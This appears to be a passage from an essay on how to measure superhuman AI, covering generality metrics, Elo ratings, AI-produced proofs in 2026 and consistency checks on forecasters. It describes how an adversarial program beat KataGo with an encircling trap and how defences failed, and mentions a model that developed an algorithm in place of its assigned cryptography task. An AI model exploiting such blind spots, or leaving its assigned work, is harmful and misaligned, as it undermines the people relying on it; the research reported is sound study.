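In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) question whether anyone needs a scale of intelligence at all. They point out that models with higher ARC-AGI scores don't always do better at practical tasks or on LMArena, a site where users choose between chatbots' answers. They would rather measure generality, meaning how broadly and reliably a system performs.

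Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions behind tests of intelligence. Generality is the aim of building systems that do well across many tasks. Stability is the belief that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and realism is the belief that a real trait called intelligence explains success. In their example, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises for all three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The last tries to give a robot a single "athletic intelligence", which can't satisfy the sports' conflicting requirements. The example shows that somebody can aim for breadth without believing in a common trait, but it isn't evidence against such a trait, since Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the last engineer fails.

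They have a stronger reply to people who think intelligence is real. Correlations between abilities can arise because tasks overlap, as Thomson showed for human tests in 1916. If overlap explains the correlations, treating intelligence as an extra trait adds nothing to our predictions.

To measure generality, Dhar and colleagues use the curves of success against difficulty that Hernández-Orallo and others developed. Two systems can have the same average score although one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some trivial ones, and we would trust them in very different situations. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system solves, and *h̄* the average difficulty of its successes. Dhar and colleagues define the spread *S* by

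*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*

and generality as 1/*S*. A small spread is supposed to indicate a system that succeeds reliably up to some level and then stops.

This formula gives the wrong result for a superintelligence. If a system solves everything up to difficulty *d* and nothing beyond, *S*² is *d*³/12. A system that stops at a difficulty of 10 then has eight times the generality of one that stops at 40, although the second can do everything the first can and much more. A better formula would measure how gradually success falls off around the difficulty where a system starts to fail. Both systems go from complete success to complete failure at a single difficulty, so both would count as perfectly general.

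Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing on many tasks gives more reliable results, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*) for *n* tasks with *m* questions each. But their derivation also includes a separate error term of about 1/√*n* for the choice of tasks, which extra questions can't reduce. With 20 tasks of 10,000 questions each, the first error is about 0.002 and the second about 0.22. Finding out whether a machine surpasses people in "virtually all domains" therefore requires testing it in many domains, because even a million more questions about chemistry wouldn't show whether it can negotiate.

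Generality is a good substitute for intelligence where "intelligence" refers to a hidden trait, because Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention such a trait. But a system could be perfectly general at the level of a mouse, so we would still need to measure how difficult its tasks are. To average over tasks, we must also decide how much each one counts, which Dhar and colleagues leave open by assuming some distribution of tasks.

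## Systems that already outperform the best people

Machines already outperform every living person in a few fields, and people established this without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The rules of chess and Go determine who wins a game, and the rules of logic determine whether a proof is valid.

### Ratings in chess and Go

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. A match like this shows that a program is better than one person, but not how it compares with an even stronger program. Players use ratings to make that comparison.

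The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system that most chess organisations now use. If two players have ratings *a* and *b*, and a draw counts as half a win, the first player's expected score in a game is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91. After each game, both ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score, so a surprising result changes them more than a predictable one.

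This is the Rasch model from test theory in different units, with opponents in place of questions. If nobody can solve a question, people's results can't show how difficult it is. But a program that beats every person can still lose to a better program, which then gets a higher rating. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (David Silver and colleagues, 2017) gives ratings of 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, 4,858 for a later version called Master, and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. The formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win about 87 of 100 games against Master, and it won 89. It also predicts about one loss in 4,000 games against the version that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 that they played.

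Elo ratings can distinguish between superhuman players, which IQ scores can't, and they don't depend on how a player thinks. But they're based on the assumption that strength is a single quantity, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

KataGo, a free Go program stronger than any professional, lost repeatedly to a program so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained this program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. The adversary let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then gradually surrounded the ring of KataGo's stones, and KataGo didn't react until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's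 help.

No set of ratings can describe these results, because the adversary would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the best professionals, and amateurs above the adversary.

The weakness was hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: extra training on positions of this kind, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trap. KataGo's rating still summarised its games against ordinary opponents well, but it didn't show how KataGo would do against someone who had searched for its weaknesses. Performance against that kind of opponent would matter more if a machine ever came into conflict with people.

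### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians don't have ratings, because two of them rarely work on the same problem under the same conditions. The best evidence that a machine surpasses them is a valid solution to a problem that specialists have long failed to solve. Several machines produced such solutions in 2026.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitable square grid gives many such pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement gives many more. The model found that some do, and nine outside mathematicians verified its proof, as The Decoder reported that month.

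The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point to another point. Some of these maps are reversible close up, meaning that two different points never land in the same place if they are near enough to each other. The conjecture was that a polynomial map that is reversible close up everywhere must also be reversible as a whole. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample. According to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point with these three coordinates:

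- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone can check that (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, 1 + *xy* is −1/2, so the first coordinate of its image is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. A longer but routine calculation shows that the map is reversible in a small enough region around every point. Ramos and colleagues also verified the example with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step.

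On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog. The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large tables, both are sums of an enormous number of terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only about *n*³ steps for a table with *n* rows. VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Researchers had been trying to prove this since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a proof-checking program.

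The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. Trying every set of three takes about *n*³ steps, and a method that students learn takes about *n*². After decades of attempts, computer scientists adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower the exponent below 2, and they used it to argue that many other problems were hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted it in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) with a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. An Anthropic model discovered the underlying algorithm in a single session without human input. It had been told to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, but developed the algorithm instead. The two researchers then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Both are leading experts on such algorithms and had tried similar approaches without success.

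The new method is useless in practice. For a list of a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1 per cent less than *n*², and the saving reaches half only when the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about another AI result from October, a faster method for deciding whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. No algorithm of the known type beats older methods until the conditions involve about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Mathematicians value these results because they settle what is possible in principle.

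They needed only an old notion of proof to accept all this. Nobody had to decide whether the models were conscious, what their IQ was or how they had thought of the answer. The successes show that machines have surpassed specialists on particular problems, but not by how much. An Elo rating counts every defeat, while companies tend to announce the problems their models solve and not the ones they fail to solve. There is also no common unit for measuring how difficult the solved problems were.

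### Solving problems as a proxy for understanding

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on the same problem, called this "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (De Toffoli and Duede 2026, *After Math*). *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd 2026) reports that about 10,000 software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. The proof has 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean code, and when Gamburd wrote, shortly after the announcement, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all of it.

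Three days later, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that language models can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics, but argued that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the field's real goal, "conceptual understanding and insight". They also warned that the "mass production" of AI proofs endangers the human culture that pursues this goal, as Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

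A proxy is useful only while it correlates with what it stands for. In the past, somebody who proved a difficult theorem almost always understood it and could teach it to others, so mathematicians could award prizes for solutions and get understanding as well. But a machine can produce a proof without anyone learning why the theorem is true. Similarly, we can infer more about a law graduate than about a chatbot from the same bar exam score.

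Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds a practical reason why people need explanations from machines as well as answers. People who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they don't know what to ask.

Some mathematicians were unconvinced. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. This is true, but each part of that proof had an author who understood it. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan complains that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they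 publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing results. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, also doubts that the profession has put understanding first.

Neither side disputes that machines can prove theorems that people couldn't. The declaration is mainly about what people understand, and it leaves open whether the machines understand anything. It does show that "mathematics" covers at least two abilities, proving theorems and making them intelligible to people. A program can check the results of only the first. A machine that outperformed every mathematician at proving theorems could still be worse than a good lecturer at explaining them.

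### Whether superintelligence would differ in degree or in kind

If a machine proves theorems faster than we do, we may still be able to understand the proofs later. But some people expect a superintelligence to have thoughts that no person could understand. In a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. If we are to a superintelligence as dogs are to us, extra time won't help us understand its thoughts.

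Bostrom had this sort of difference in mind when he distinguished quality superintelligence from greater speed and greater numbers. Other animals lack talents that every healthy person has, such as the use of complex language. There may similarly be talents that no person has ever had, and we might not notice that we lack them.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects this picture in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A computer with a certain basic set of operations can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that people have crossed a similar threshold for explanations. Dogs can't create explanations, and running a dog's mind faster wouldn't help it create any. People can keep creating better explanations without limit, so a person could in principle understand anything that can be explained. A superintelligence would have more speed and memory,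 but people could add to their own with computers and notebooks.

Deutsch's threshold would explain why Vinge's comparison fails, but Deutsch's argument needs more than the ability to carry out any computation. Searle's man in the Chinese Room can follow every step of a program and still not understand what it is about. Deutsch has to assume that every explanation comes in parts that a person can grasp and then put together. Hassabis claimed in his argument with LeCun that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, but that doesn't show that a person can understand every explanation either.

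Saying that people could follow a proof "in principle" also ignores the length of a human life. Someone reading one line of the Navier–Stokes code per minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about five years to finish. A proof ten times as long would take more than 50 years. In practice, a mathematician would read the 166 pages instead, because Lean code spells out many steps that people can skip. But a long enough proof would take more than a lifetime to read in any form, so people could no more follow it than a thought of some alien kind, even though it differed from an ordinary proof only in length.

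Gamburd expects machines to produce unreadable proofs soon. Developers train the machines using proof checkers, which accept a tangled proof as readily as a clear one. So even if Deutsch is right that a readable explanation always exists, this training may do nothing to steer machines toward it.

### Whether people can learn what machines find

Researchers can investigate the dispute by trying to teach people what a machine has discovered. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games. They searched its internal activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They then dropped patterns that seemed to appear in human games, and kept only those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. The remaining patterns were candidates for chess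 concepts that people didn't have.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and then solved a new set of puzzles. All four did better on the new set, though some improved much more than others.

Judging by this experiment, people can probably be taught some of what a superhuman program knows. The evidence is thin, because only four players took part and no control group practised without AlphaZero's help. If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, all four would have improved by chance in about one in 16 such experiments. A more important limitation for the dispute is that Schut and colleagues deliberately removed patterns that a weaker program couldn't learn, so their results can't show whether grandmasters could learn everything AlphaZero knows.

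The Jacobian counterexample is a better test in one respect, because nobody chose it for being easy to teach. At first it looked like a miracle, because making the map reversible near every point requires more than a thousand coefficients to cancel, far more than anyone can adjust. One day after the announcement, Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new, building on a geometric explanation others had already found.

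The explanation begins with ordinary multiplication. The cubic polynomial (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways, since any of its three factors can be the linear one. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic, just as the counterexample sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). But if the scale of the factors is fixed and they share no root, the multiplication can be reversed near any such pair. A very slight change in the cubic moves each root only a little, so we can still tell which one came from the linear factor.

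This explains most of the miracle. The remaining difficulty is to restrict the pairs of polynomials so that they correspond exactly to the points of ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao showed by calculation that one kind of restriction works, but wrote that he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why. He also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations.

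People did even more with the 3SUM result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams needed about 18 pages to explain its central step, a method for multiplying tables of numbers when only some of the entries matter. Their paper appeared on 5 October 2026, and the first simplification followed nine days later.

That simplification, Karingula and Lovett's *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), cut the central step to about 7 pages but gave a slightly smaller saving. Karingula and Lovett used a large group of AI agents to explore possible proofs, then refined the result with help from OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

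In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) published a different method in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* that takes about 5 pages. It uses the fact that adding two binary numbers involves no carrying if they have no 1 in the same place. For example, 6 is 0110 and 9 is 1001, so their sum, 15, is 1111, which combines their 1s. For such pairs, addition is the same as merging the two sets of positions that hold 1s, and computer scientists already had a fast way to count the pairs of sets that merge into a given set. Most pairs of numbers share a 1 somewhere, so the method scrambles the numbers at random enough times that the right pair is likely to have no shared 1s at least once.

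Chan and colleagues suggest that conceptual understanding may now matter more than small improvements in speed, and their own work is an example. Their simpler method also refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, at least when the terms are whole numbers. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed such problems as open because their approach didn't seem to extend to them. The result supports Cohn's view that understanding and usefulness are hard to separate.

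So far, the evidence favours a difference in degree. People understood most of the Jacobian counterexample within a day and found a simpler route to the 3SUM result within weeks, though often with AI's help. That help is consistent with Deutsch's view, since he expects people to extend their minds with tools. But these are early cases, and both discoveries used mathematics that people had already developed. The 3SUM algorithm modifies a method from 1982.

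Gamburd describes two tests that would tell us more. In August 2026 Timothy Gowers observed that AI's successes had mostly been counterexamples, which a machine can find by drawing on wide knowledge and trying unpromising paths. He proposed looking for proofs whose methods are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. The later proofs of VP ≠ VNP can't be counterexamples, because they have to rule out every possible shortcut, but that doesn't show whether their methods will come to seem natural. Peter Sarnak proposed giving a machine a famous conjecture without any human theory to build on, and predicted that it would fail. If it succeeded, we might know that important statements were true without understanding why, and the case for a difference in kind would be much stronger.

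### Answers that nobody can check

Nothing like a proof checker exists for many of the abilities in Bostrom's definition. Nobody can look up what the world will be like in 2060, or whether a judge should release a particular defendant. If a machine's answer differs from the experts', it may be wrong, or it may reflect something they missed.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed looking for contradictions between a model's answers. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a treaty will be in force in 2060 and, in a separate conversation, a 40 per cent chance that it won't. These should add up to 100 per cent, but they add up to 110. We can't tell which answer is wrong, but at least one must be off by 5 percentage points or more.

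Researchers found contradictions in the outputs of AI systems in three areas. A superhuman chess program gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible because a record changes only when somebody beats it. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

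*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) developed the method further by measuring a contradiction by the profit a trader could make from it. If the model in the treaty example bought bets at its own odds, a trader could charge it 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the treaty is in force and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it isn't. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 either way, making 10 cents. Paleka and colleagues also tested models on questions whose answers later became known, and found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

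This makes consistency a useful proxy for accuracy where nobody can check the answers yet, but it could stop being one if developers trained models to be consistent. A model can easily learn to make two probabilities add up to 100 per cent without learning anything about treaties. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain and a 70 per cent chance of no rain every day passes this check, as does one who knows tomorrow's weather.

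Contradictions don't rule out superhuman ability either. The chess program gave contradictory answers and would still have beaten any grandmaster. Consistency checks can therefore show that some of a machine's answers are wrong, but not whether the machine is better than people overall.

They are weakest where people disagree about values. Two advisers might each give consistent advice about taxes yet recommend opposite policies, because one cares more about equality and the other about growth. Asking more questions would clarify these priorities, but it wouldn't show which adviser was wiser.
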